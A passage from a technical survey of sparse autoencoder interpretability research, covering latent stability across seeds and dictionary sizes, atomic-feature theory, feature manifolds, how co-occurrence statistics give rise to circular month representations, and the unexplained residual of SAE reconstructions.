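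Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers train SAEs. *Aligned Training* traces part of it to the encoder and decoder being free to point in different directions, and reports that aligning them makes runs agree more. More data helps too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched latents was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference after 5 million. A latent that fires on one token in a million would fire about five times in the smaller sample, leaving very few examples to learn it from.

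Training on more data does not always lead two runs to the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the runs converge when they share an objective, their samples represent the same data, training reaches the best solution, and that solution is unique except for the order of the latents. A plain circle in the data breaks the last condition, because any rotation of the latents that tile it is equally good.

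### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the disagreement is compatible with a fixed list of features, which they call atoms. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K atoms from a list of M, each with a non-negative strength, and that the directions of any 2K atoms are far enough from cancelling one another. They prove that if the data cover all combinations of K atoms and their strengths, every exact dictionary needs at least K active latents on some input, and any exact dictionary with fewer than M latents needs at least 2K on some input.

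This seems to conflict with the finding that an SAE keeps adding combinations until it has one latent per ray of data, but the two theories measure sparsity differently. Suppose "red" and "triangle" vary in strength independently. A single "red triangle" latent cannot reconstruct every ratio of the two, so some inputs still need two latents, and the maximum number of active latents per input stays the same. The sum of the latent values can still fall, which reduces the original SAE penalty.

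A real SAE has too few latents for every atom. For this case Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions for all atoms less common than the m-th. A near-optimal dictionary of m latents recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. The proof requires that no atom always accompanies another, although a second theorem covers a simple hierarchy. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, and the dictionary recovers more of the list, starting with the commonest atoms.

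The guarantee is weak: if the frequency of the i-th atom is proportional to i^(−1.5), the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only as the cube root of m, the number of latents. For 131,072 latents, that is about 51 atoms, ignoring the constant. SAEs recovered many more in simulations, so the argument depends mostly on the experiments.

### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mainly so that software can compare texts. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on embeddings of about 90 million texts.

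The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. When decoder directions were paired one-to-one with a threshold of 0.7, about 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries did. In the 32,768-latent dictionaries, the share was 49% for the Gemini model and 39% for the other, even though those latents had to reappear in only two larger dictionaries. Common latents were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the recovery principle implies.

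As a control, Peng and colleagues changed only the seed for the Gemini model, and 92% of latents matched at a dictionary size of 512, 87% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. At 32,768, a latent was only slightly less likely to reappear in both larger dictionaries than in a second run of the same size, so much of the apparent effect of size there may be ordinary variation between runs.

Dictionaries trained on different collections of text should also share latents. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across these dictionaries, compared with at most 15% of the directions found by principal component analysis. Principal component analysis is a weak baseline, because its components must be perpendicular, and those with similar variance can rotate when the data change slightly. The overlap between dictionaries is substantial, but the comparison with principal components provides little evidence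 about whether the shared latents are atoms.

The boldest prediction is that, if atoms include both general and specific features, a general latent that disappears through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues tested this on the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. At every level of all three hierarchies, the dictionary whose single latents best identified the categories was one of the two largest.

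Latents for the letter A show this pattern. In the dictionary of 512 latents, the best latent for words starting with A fired on 96% of those starting with "ab". In the dictionary of 2,048, the best one fired on only 24%, and a separate latent fired on most of the rest. In the dictionary of 131,072, the best one again fired on 95%, but there was also a latent for "ab".

Peng and colleagues explain this by comparing latents to molecules, whose atoms are simpler features. Suppose an SAE has to represent "pet", "dog" and "cat". A single latent will point mostly along "pet" and fire on both animals. With two latents, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so neither latent fires on all pets. With three, the SAE can represent each feature separately. On this account, many clusters of similar directions consist of molecules that share an atom. Consistent with this, the median cosine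 similarity among latents for words starting with A fell from 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the largest.

But the number of active latents also rose with dictionary size, from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents too, the dip for the letter A disappeared. They acknowledge that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents. If so, the return of the general latent is good evidence that sparsity matters, but it does little to show that increasing dictionary size alone brings lost features back.

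### How far does this carry to language models?

Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the layers of language models. There are reasons to expect these layers to differ from embeddings, which are finished summaries of texts. A language model has an activation for every token, and later layers compute with it, so the activation has to hold temporary information such as the number of characters since the last line break.

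Comparisons between SAEs of one size give some idea of how the two settings differ:

| Activations | Latents | Rule | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Several sizes | Nearest decoder direction, 0.7 | 94% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | One-to-one, encoder and decoder, 0.7 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | One-to-one, encoder and decoder, 0.7 | 30% |
| Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | One-to-one, decoder, 0.7 | 87% |
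| Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | One-to-one, decoder, 0.7 | 54.5% |

At about 32,000 latents, agreement is fairly similar for the embedding model and Pythia, especially since the rule for Pythia was stricter. In both settings, agreement falls as dictionaries get wider, so that trend seems to carry over from one model to the other.

General latents may not always return as dictionaries grow. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found that absorption of first letters got worse with larger dictionaries, whereas Peng and colleagues found that recovery of first letters generally improved. The increase in the number of active latents (L0) could account for the difference, because absorption also got worse as L0 fell. A direct test would be to train SAEs of several widths on one language-model layer, with several values of L0 at each width, and look for the same dip and recovery.

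### When curves use up the dictionary

The recovery principle assumes that one latent is enough for each feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* asks what happens when some features are curves or surfaces that can absorb any number of latents. It treats training as dividing a budget. Feature i appears on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, and its loss is Lᵢ(nᵢ) when nᵢ latents represent it. The best SAE chooses these numbers to minimise

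p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + … = N.

If every feature needs just one latent, the best use of N latents is to cover the N most common features, so the list grows with the dictionary, as Peng and colleagues predict. But a curve can benefit from more than one latent. If a curve appears on one token in a hundred and a simple feature appears on one in a million, another latent for the curve is the better choice as long as it reduces the loss per appearance by more than a ten-thousandth of what the simple feature's first latent would.

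For the long-run result, the paper assumes that pᵢ is proportional to i^−(1+α) and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β. When α is large, features quickly become rare. When β is small, adding latents to a feature keeps reducing its loss for a long time. The number of features discovered grows in proportion to the dictionary size N if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. For example, with α = 0.7 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about four times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on that manifold.

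The paper does not settle whether real SAEs are in this regime. It measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. To estimate α, it ranked Gemma Scope latents by how often they fire and found that frequency falls with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. The paper interprets these slopes as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, which would put SAEs in the bad regime. But its own formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), so the measurements imply a negative α, and a positive β cannot be smaller than that. This is evidence against the bad regime, but it is weak because splitting and absorption change how often latents fire.

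The paper's strongest argument against the bad regime is that its SAEs stopped adding latents early when points on a manifold also varied in strength, as they do for the weekdays. In some Gemma Scope dictionaries, 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97, which could be a sign of tiling. In the dictionary the researchers examined, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning they did not fire once in over 250 million tokens. Many of the surviving latents respond to single digits or letters, so the SAE may have started to tile a manifold and then stopped using some of the tiles.

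### What makes two latents the same?

Most of these comparisons match decoder directions, but two latents can also be similar in when they fire or how they affect the model's output. Suvorikova and colleagues define a similarity measure for each. Firing similarity is the average product of the two latents' values, scaled so that identical patterns score 1. Causal similarity compares how the output changes when each latent's contribution is removed.

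If the rest of the network is linear, causal similarity equals firing similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions' effects on the output. For example, two latents with a firing similarity of 0.8 and a cosine of 0.9 between their effects have a causal similarity of 0.72. Latents at right angles can therefore have the same effect if later layers process their directions the same way, while latents that share a direction but never fire together have a causal similarity of zero.

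One-to-one pairing also handles splitting badly. If one latent splits into three that divide its inputs among them and each carry a third of its squared activity, the original's firing similarity with each is √(1/3), or about 0.58. At a threshold of 0.7, all four latents would count as unmatched, even though the three together fire on exactly the same inputs as the original.

Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, a method for moving material between two sets of piles with the smallest total penalty. Each latent is a pile whose size is its average squared value, and the penalty for moving material is larger between latents that fire more differently. In the example, a third of the original latent's pile would go to each of its replacements.

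Two latents can therefore match partly, and the match can be closer in one direction than the other. In two SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories, one latent from each run responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan moved 98.75% of the first latent's pile to the second, where it made up only 55% of the pile, so the second latent evidently covers what the first does and a good deal more.

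### A stable core and an unstable tail

Counting latents gives rare ones the same weight as common ones. Suvorikova and colleagues weighted latents by their activity and found that weak latents accounted for a disproportionate share of the mismatch between seeds. Across GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and another small model, the strongest latents, which together had half of the total activity, accounted for 16–29% of the mismatch. The weakest, with only 10% of the activity, accounted for 28–40%.

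*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It finds that latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable latents each add little and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. Ghosh and colleagues report that the paper also found that unstable latents concentrate in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur, which suggests that different runs represent the same subspaces with different axes.

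A three-dimensional example shows how this can make a matching rule fail. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The directions within each set are perpendicular to each other, and both sets span the same space, but no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other. With a threshold of 0.7, no latents would count as shared.

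Most of the results fit this pattern, in which common features are stable and rare ones are not. Small dictionaries contain mainly common features, so they agree well across seeds and many of their latents reappear in larger dictionaries. Larger dictionaries add rare latents, which have fewer training examples and more alternatives that would work equally well. The 30% of latents shared in Llama may therefore account for much more than 30% of the reconstruction. This is of little help to someone looking for a rare concept, since a latent for it is more likely to depend on the seed.

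It is less clear that the unstable latents are molecules that would separate into stable atoms if more latents could be active. Paulo and Belrose found that raising the number of active latents in Pythia dictionaries made those trained from two different seeds agree less. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, giving smaller dictionaries 128 active latents usually reduced the share of their latents that persisted in larger ones. Too many active latents can cause a dictionary to learn wrong directions, so both experiments may have used too many, but neither establishes the right number.

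## What does feature geometry say about the structure of natural data?

Language models of different sizes, from different companies, arrange the months and the days of the week in circles. These models have little in common except that they learned from similar text. If the text is the source of these shapes, researchers could infer facts about language, or even about the world it describes, from a network's geometry. To do so, they need to know how the statistics of text produce the shapes, and they have to rule out the network and the autoencoder as the source.

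### From a table of counts to a circle

The clearest account of the mechanism concerns word embeddings. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from Pᵢⱼ, the probability that words i and j appear near each other. They compare it with PᵢPⱼ, the value for two unrelated words:

Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

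The entry of M for a pair of words is 0 if the words are unrelated and 2/3 if they appear together twice as often as chance. Word2vec, a standard embedding algorithm, approximately chooses vectors whose dot products match M as closely as the number of dimensions allows. The best solution uses the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues as coordinates, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

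Now take only the twelve months, and suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the gap between them, so that January and March have the same value as June and August. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the table a circulant matrix. Write c(g) for the value at a gap of g months, and consider the vector whose entry for month j is cos(30°·kj), a wave that repeats k times a year. Multiplying row i of the table by this wave gives

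Σ c(g) cos(30°·k(i + g)) = cos(30°·ki) × Σ c(g) cos(30°·kg),

where g runs over the twelve possible gaps. The sine terms cancel because g months forward and g months back have the same value. The table therefore returns the same wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue, so most of the waves come in pairs.

For a numerical example, let the value be 1 at a gap of zero and halve with each extra month, down to 1/64 at six months:

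| Waves per year | Eigenvalue | Share of the variance among months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95 | none |
| 1 | 1.98, twice | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98, twice | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61, twice | 13% |
| 4 | 0.42, twice | 9% |
| 5 | 0.36, twice | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33, once | 4% |

The constant wave gives every month the same coordinate, so subtracting the average removes it. The leading pair of waves then puts month j at 0.58 (cos 30°j, sin 30°j), which places the months on a circle in calendar order. The next pair goes around twice a year and bends the circle out of its plane, so a three-dimensional plot looks like a saddle.

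A circle in calendar order also shows that the association between months weakens as the gap grows, because the symmetry alone does not guarantee that order. If writers mostly mentioned each month with the one half a year away, the waves with two cycles a year could have the largest eigenvalue, and January and July would land on the same point.

Historical years don't wrap around, so their table of associations is not circulant. Karkada and colleagues show that when the association between two years falls exponentially with the gap between them, the coordinates are still waves, but their frequencies are no longer whole numbers. The slowest waves trace an open arch, and the faster ones add ripples like those in the character-counting curve of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A random walk gives a similar arch, so the arch is evidence of little more than gradual change.

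### Does real text have this symmetry?

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 3.4 million Wikipedia articles, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The values for months depended mainly on the gap, and an exponential curve wrapped around the year fitted them well. Word embeddings computed from the counts formed the predicted circle, as did the activations of Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The agreement was judged largely by eye. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute size, partly because the derivation assumes M has no negative eigenvalues, whereas in the real data about half are negative.

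The exceptions are also informative. "May" is off the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it is off the circle when the prompt is just the month's name, but with the longer prompt it moves onto the circle in later layers. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them.

Geography is similar. If the association between two of the 48 contiguous US states depends only on the distance between them, the main components of the states' representations should vary slowly across the country. They do in word embeddings, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma. But in Gemma the researchers had to discard the largest component, which mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. Gemma also splits years into digits, so 1735 and 1835 have similar activations. These two effects come from the tokenizer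 rather than from geography or history.

In the most surprising test, the researchers set every month–month entry in the table to zero, as if months were unrelated to one another, and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. With "May" left out, the other months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products nearly matched the original values.

This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". If hundreds of words depend on the time of year, the eigenvalues for the yearly waves grow with the number of such words. The deletion affects only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, so the months' positions still follow from their relations to the other words. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not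 restore the order.

The circle reflects a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects a large part of the vocabulary, not just how often "January" occurs near "February". It also depends on compression, because embeddings with as many dimensions as words could have reproduced the deleted entries exactly and lost the circle.

### When does a network keep the shape?

A network trained on data with a cyclic structure does not always arrange its features in a circle. Prieto and colleagues showed this by training a ReLU autoencoder on twelve artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle, varying only the autoencoder's width. With fewer than six dimensions, it arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove interference. With twelve, the features were all perpendicular to each other, so the angles between them no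 longer reflected the cycle.

The circle is useful in a narrow network because correlated features can help reconstruct one another. If twelve monthly quantities always follow a single yearly wave whose height and timing vary, their directions can lie in a plane, 30 degrees apart, each with a squared length of 1/6. A readout along January's direction then recovers January's value exactly, with one sixth coming from January itself and five sixths from interference, the overlaps with the other months' directions.

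Such a solution also needs smaller weights. If an autoencoder stores d features separately and filters out the interference, the sum of its squared weights is about d. If it keeps only the m main axes of variation, the sum is m. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the first sum is about 10,000 and the second is 200. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours arrangements that follow the correlations. In the earlier word-list model, the clusters of related words weakened when the width rose from 200 to 800 but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

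Elhage and colleagues took the merging of correlated features in their toy models as a hint that superposition interacts with something like principal component analysis. The word-list model has both superposition and this PCA-like behavior. A linear decoder could accurately read out its 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU. The reconstruction of "Beatles" was almost useless when no other word was present but quite good in real passages, where the band members' surnames supplied much of the signal. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of passages containing "Beatles". A direction that mostly reflects the words that usually appear with a given word is better evidence about the text than about that word.

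Different groups of words also lost their structure at different widths. As the autoencoder got wider, the features for the months became nearly perpendicular to one another while those for the Roman numerals were still in order. A missing circle is therefore poor evidence that the data have no cycle. Two concepts with equally regular statistics may also look different in the same network.

The geometry also depends on the training objective. Word2vec has to make dot products match co-occurrence, so its geometry reflects correlations even when it has plenty of dimensions. An autoencoder only has to reconstruct its input, so its geometry can omit those correlations when it has enough dimensions. Language models are trained on a different objective, predicting the next token, which limits how directly either result applies to them.

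### Shapes that come from the task

Some maps, like the circles for clock arithmetic, arise even though no inputs are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the relative position of two US cities, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver. They used the thousand most populous cities and showed each pair only once, so the cities had no meaningful co-occurrence pattern. The network still learned a map. A linear probe fitted on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98.

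The network also used the map. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the coordinate directions. When they removed those directions instead, accuracy fell to 22%, about what guessing among four quadrants would give. In a network trained on clock arithmetic, keeping only the relevant sines and cosines gave 94% accuracy, and removing them gave 3%.

These features are called value-coding because a direction represents a quantity such as latitude, whereas a presence-coding feature represents whether something, such as a word, is present. The city map still reflects structure in the data, but that structure comes from the correct answers rather than from which inputs occur together. A language model can learn from both sources. Month names occur with seasonal words, and a circular code also helps answer questions such as "What is four months after May?" Finding a circle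 therefore does not show which source produced it.

### Does distance along a curve mean anything?

A curve can put points in the right order and still distort the distances between them. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) works out when these distances are meaningful. It treats a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, such as dates and the number of days between them. Its main assumption is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their representations is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values.

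For vectors of length one, the squared distance between two points is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. When d is small, this is approximately −2g′(0)d², so a small step in the concept produces a step of proportional length in the network. These steps add up, so any path along the curve is √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding path in the concept. The straight-line distance between distant points need not be proportional to their distance in the concept.

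Modell and colleagues tested the idea on colours and dates in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, and on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. They estimated distance along each curve by connecting every point to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through those connections. For dates, this distance had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them, treating the year as a circle. For colours, the fit to distance around the colour wheel was weaker.

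The years were in nearly perfect order, but the distances between them did not match the number of years separating them. The distances instead matched differences in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. A plausible reason is that people write about recent years in more detail. But the researchers adopted this scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The scale also fits poorly with the symmetry in Wikipedia, where a gap of one year means about the same in any period.

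The two theories also differ at very short distances. If similarity falls exponentially with the gap d, as in the Wikipedia counts, it has a sharp peak at zero, and the squared distance between neighbours is proportional to d instead of d². Each doubling of the number of points along such a curve then multiplies its measured length by about 1.4, so the curve has no definite length. Keeping only the slowest waves smooths the curve and gives it one. This may partly explain why Modell and colleagues usually had to project activations onto a few principal components before the distances made sense, although they suspect that the discarded components contain further meaning. Their shortest routes can also be badly wrong when noise connects distant parts of a curve, so the method is not ready for automatic use on thousands of concepts.

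### Structure over time in text

A language model's activations change as it processes a text, but counts of word pairs ignore the text's order. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured these changes in two models. Across many texts, the activations at later positions occupied more dimensions. The activations for up to 500 preceding tokens could also account for as much as 80% of the variance of the current token's activation.

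In a space the size of Gemma 2 2B's, 500 random directions would capture about 22% of a random vector. Activations are far from random, so those from unrelated text would capture more than that, and the 80% figure overstates how much a particular passage determines what comes next. Still, artificial sequences whose pattern of correlations stayed constant over time did not show the same growth in dimension. This suggests that text accumulates information a model needs to keep, such as the topic and who is present in a scene.

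A standard SAE encodes each token separately, and its loss treats the sparsity of each code as independent of the others. Lubana and colleagues trained an alternative that splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 against the slowly changing half of the activations and 0.18 against the fast half. A TopK SAE scored 0.35 against the slow half and 0.54 against the fast half, so its latents mostly follow changes from one token to the next.

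They also tested fifty synthetic stories with clear event boundaries. The predictable parts for two tokens were much more alike if the tokens belonged to the same event, but SAE codes did not generally show this pattern. Some of this effect could be due to smoothing, because the method averages over earlier tokens and tokens in the same event tend to be close together. Comparing pairs at equal distances, within events and across boundaries, would show how much smoothing contributes.

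The results for sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, are harder to explain by smoothing. The predictable part grouped the words according to the correct reading, while the SAE codes followed the misleading one. Grammar and plot therefore do affect the geometry, but someone who looks only at which latents fire on single tokens could easily miss this.

### Structure in images

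Images help test whether these ideas are specific to language. DINOv2, the vision model in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, divides an image into small square patches and computes an activation for each. Within an image, the activations vary smoothly between neighbouring patches and often change at the edges of objects. Some of this smoothness could come from position, which the network receives as an input. But position takes up only about two dimensions by the last layers, and the smoothness remains after those dimensions are removed. It probably arises because adjacent patches of a photograph usually show the same thing.

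Three latents in the dictionary fire on nearly every image and indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Since the network receives position as an input, these latents are little evidence about the structure of photographs. The latents most useful for estimating depth are more informative. They fall into three groups, which respond to converging lines, to shadows and to changes in fine texture. DINOv2 was trained without depth labels, so photographs alone must contain enough regularity for a network to learn these cues.

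But in the DINOv2 dictionary, joint firing is only weakly correlated with similarity of direction. The correlation across pairs of latents is 0.28, so one accounts for about 8% of the variance in the other, and the autoencoder itself may produce part of the correlation.

This does not refute the account based on word counts, because joint firing on one patch is a narrow measure. Latents for two dog breeds may never fire on the same patch even though both breeds appear in the same kinds of scene. Similarly, the months still form a circle when no two of them occur together. Still, the angles in a dictionary are not a reliable record of which things occur together.

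### The network that draws giraffes

A further problem with using an SAE to study data is that its latents may represent categories the network doesn't use. Suppose a network draws animals on request. Its first half reduces the request to fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its second half draws a picture from those numbers. An SAE trained on the second half would probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". But the second half never uses the category "giraffe". Given numbers that describe a unicorn, it would draw a unicorn, even if it had never drawn one before.

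The SAE loss supports the objection. Suppose the fifty numbers have perpendicular directions and all equal 1 for a giraffe. The values of fifty separate latents would add up to 50, but a single giraffe latent could produce the same vector with a value of √50, or about 7.1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a latent for the animal over latents for the variables that the network uses.

A defender of SAEs can reply that language models perform a huge number of tasks but only a few at a time. Even if the variables for drawing animals are all active together, they are inactive in a passage of Latin or computer code, so they are sparse across the data as a whole. Dictionary space is also limited. Giving each of a thousand animals its own latent would take a thousand latents, while describing them with fifty numbers would take at most a hundred, two per number to cover both signs, which leaves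 900 for other tasks.

This reply is somewhat persuasive for small dictionaries, but the pressure to use few latents weakens as dictionaries grow. Dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B already spread curved concepts over more latents than necessary, which suggests that limited space doesn't reliably make an SAE find the compact description.

This objection is less damaging for someone studying the data. A "giraffe" latent is misleading about how the network draws, but it correctly identifies requests for giraffes as a distinct group. This leaves open how much of that grouping the network had to learn.

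### Three controls

One way to find out is to train an SAE on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In an informal experiment, researchers did this with the small model Pythia-70M. Most of the latents fired on more than a tenth of all tokens with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to single tokens. When the researchers kept the trained embedding layer and randomized everything after it, some latents responded to groups such as "make", "makes" and "making". The SAEs for the fully trained model looked much better.

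Automated scores for the descriptions of latents were similar for trained and random networks, possibly because single-token latents are easy to describe. A good average score therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has found anything the network learned. The experiment with the embedding layer also suggests that word families can appear in a dictionary without any learned computation after that layer. Comparisons with random networks can't show whether the extra structure in a trained network comes from the text or from how the network was built, since training involves both.

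If two networks arrange the same concepts in the same way, the arrangement is unlikely to be an accident of one network. Lan and colleagues found similar layouts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but this is only moderate evidence that the layout comes from the data, because the two models have the same tokenizer and a similar design. The match between Gemma and embeddings computed from Wikipedia counts is more convincing, because those embeddings don't involve attention, layers or an SAE.

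Interventions answer the giraffe objection directly for the concepts they cover. Bhalla and colleagues changed a model's outputs by moving activations along curves, as did Wurgaft and colleagues, and *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition (2026)* reports that steering Llama 2 7B along a curve for time shifts its answers about release years. These experiments show that the position on the curve affects the output, but not why the curve has its shape. To find that out, researchers have to change the data, as Karkada and colleagues did when they deleted the month counts. Repeating their test on a language model would require retraining it on edited text, which is far more expensive.

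### Which claims about data hold up?

The best-supported claims are about which words are used in similar ways. In text, the months form a cycle and nearby states are related. Both patterns appear in raw counts as well as in the networks, so the geometry adds little in these cases. It is more useful as a guide to what to count, since a kink in a curve or an unexpected group of latents can point to a pattern nobody had looked for. Checking the data can then confirm the pattern or reveal a quirk, such as state names that are two tokens long.

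Feature geometry gives much weaker support to claims that the data lacks some structure or has a particular number of categories. A circle can disappear in a wider network, and one giraffe latent can split into several in a larger dictionary, even though the data is the same.

Even a well-supported shape reflects what people write, which does not always match how the world is. The wavelengths of visible light run along a line from red to violet, but in OpenAI's text embeddings the colours form a loop that passes from blue through purple back to red, as on a colour wheel. The embedding model could have learned this loop from the way people describe colours.

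## What do dictionaries leave out, and how well do they serve in use?

Decoder directions and codes describe only the part of an activation that an SAE reconstructs. Researchers call the rest, x − x̂, the residual or dark matter. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied it in the Gemma Scope dictionaries and a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, and found it to be large and surprisingly regular.

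### Is there a floor?

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they compared dictionaries of different sizes, all with about 60 active latents per token. Shi and colleagues give the curve that they fitted, where N is the number of latents:

unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 N^(−0.317)

By this formula, a dictionary of 16,384 latents leaves 31% of the variance unexplained, and one with about a million leaves 22%. As N grows, this share approaches 18.6%, so no increase in dictionary size would bring it below that.

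That floor is extrapolated from the fitted curve, which comes within one percentage point of it only at about 47 million latents, far beyond the sizes measured. A power law that falls to zero can match the values at 16,384 and one million latents and differ from the fitted curve by only about one percentage point in between. The dictionaries also differed slightly in L0, which itself affects the error. Even if the floor is real, it applies to SAEs of this kind at this L0, not necessarily to other methods.

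The crowding of feature directions does not imply a floor on the residual either. The Welch bound limits how cleanly a linear readout can separate overlapping features, but an SAE's encoder is nonlinear. The residual measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activation, and the SAE can do this well even when its latents are wrong. Shi and colleagues find no argument that connects the Welch bound to the residual.

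Gao and colleagues needed a similar constant for their dictionaries and suspected that part of each activation has no sparse structure. To test this, they trained SAEs on Gaussian noise. With N latents, the error fell as N^(−0.04) on noise and as N^(−0.26) on GPT-2 small activations. At those rates, ten times as many latents would remove about 9% of the error on noise and 45% on real activations. A noisy component in the activations would therefore look much like a floor on the error, but the test doesn't show that activations contain such a component.

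### How predictable is the residual?

Engels and colleagues then fitted a linear map to predict the residual from the activation, using 150,000 activations for fitting and another 97,000 for testing. Its average R² across coordinates ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, depending on the dictionary. If an SAE had no latents along some axis, the residual would contain the activation's whole component along that axis, and a linear map could predict that part perfectly. Shrinkage would also be predictable, since a reconstruction that is 10% too short but otherwise accurate leaves a residual equal to a tenth of the activation. But the predicted residual had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation, so shrinkage explains only part of the result.

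The squared length of the residual was even easier to predict, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95, as we would expect if the residual is a sum of nearly perpendicular features that the SAE has not learned. Suppose two such features have directions f₁ and f₂, with strengths 3 and 1 when they are on. The squared length is 9, 1 or 10, depending on which are on, and the dot product of the activation with 3f₁ + f₂ gives the same values. However, the test does not distinguish straight features from curved ones. A cone of weekdays would also pass, because its shared axis indicates that some weekday is present and every weekday adds the same squared length.

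Wider dictionaries at a fixed L0 left a smaller predictable part of the residual, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same size in the two middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely. They suggest that the predictable part consists mostly of dense structure and features the SAE has yet to learn, and that the SAE itself introduces most of the unpredictable part. SAEs trained on each part weakly support this, leaving 54% of the variance unexplained for the predictable part and 59% for the unpredictable part. Both parts matter to the model, since each raised prediction error roughly in proportion to its size.

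To check their interpretation, the researchers treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were the true activations and added known amounts of noise. The estimates tracked the noise well. But when the researchers built the artificial activations from random directions instead of the SAE's decoder directions, the method gave misleading results even without noise. Its validity therefore seems to depend on some property of real decoder directions that random ones lack, and nobody has identified that property.

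Engels and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and searched for better codes with gradient pursuit, a stronger solver that adds latents one at a time. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part. The unpredictable part therefore probably doesn't come mainly from a simple encoder's difficulty with overlapping directions.

### Rare, dense and curved features

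The best-supported explanation for part of the residual is that some features are rare. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some features were thousands of times rarer than others, it recovered 43%, mainly the most common ones. The directions were equally crowded in both cases, so crowding cannot explain the drop.

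The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 70% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions in the uneven data and almost none in the even data. Crowding may have contributed to these failures. With twenty active features and a typical overlap of 0.1, each readout has interference of about 0.45, compared with 0.13 in the earlier example based on Gemma 2 2B. The experiment kept the number of dimensions fixed, so it doesn't test whether crowding was a cause.

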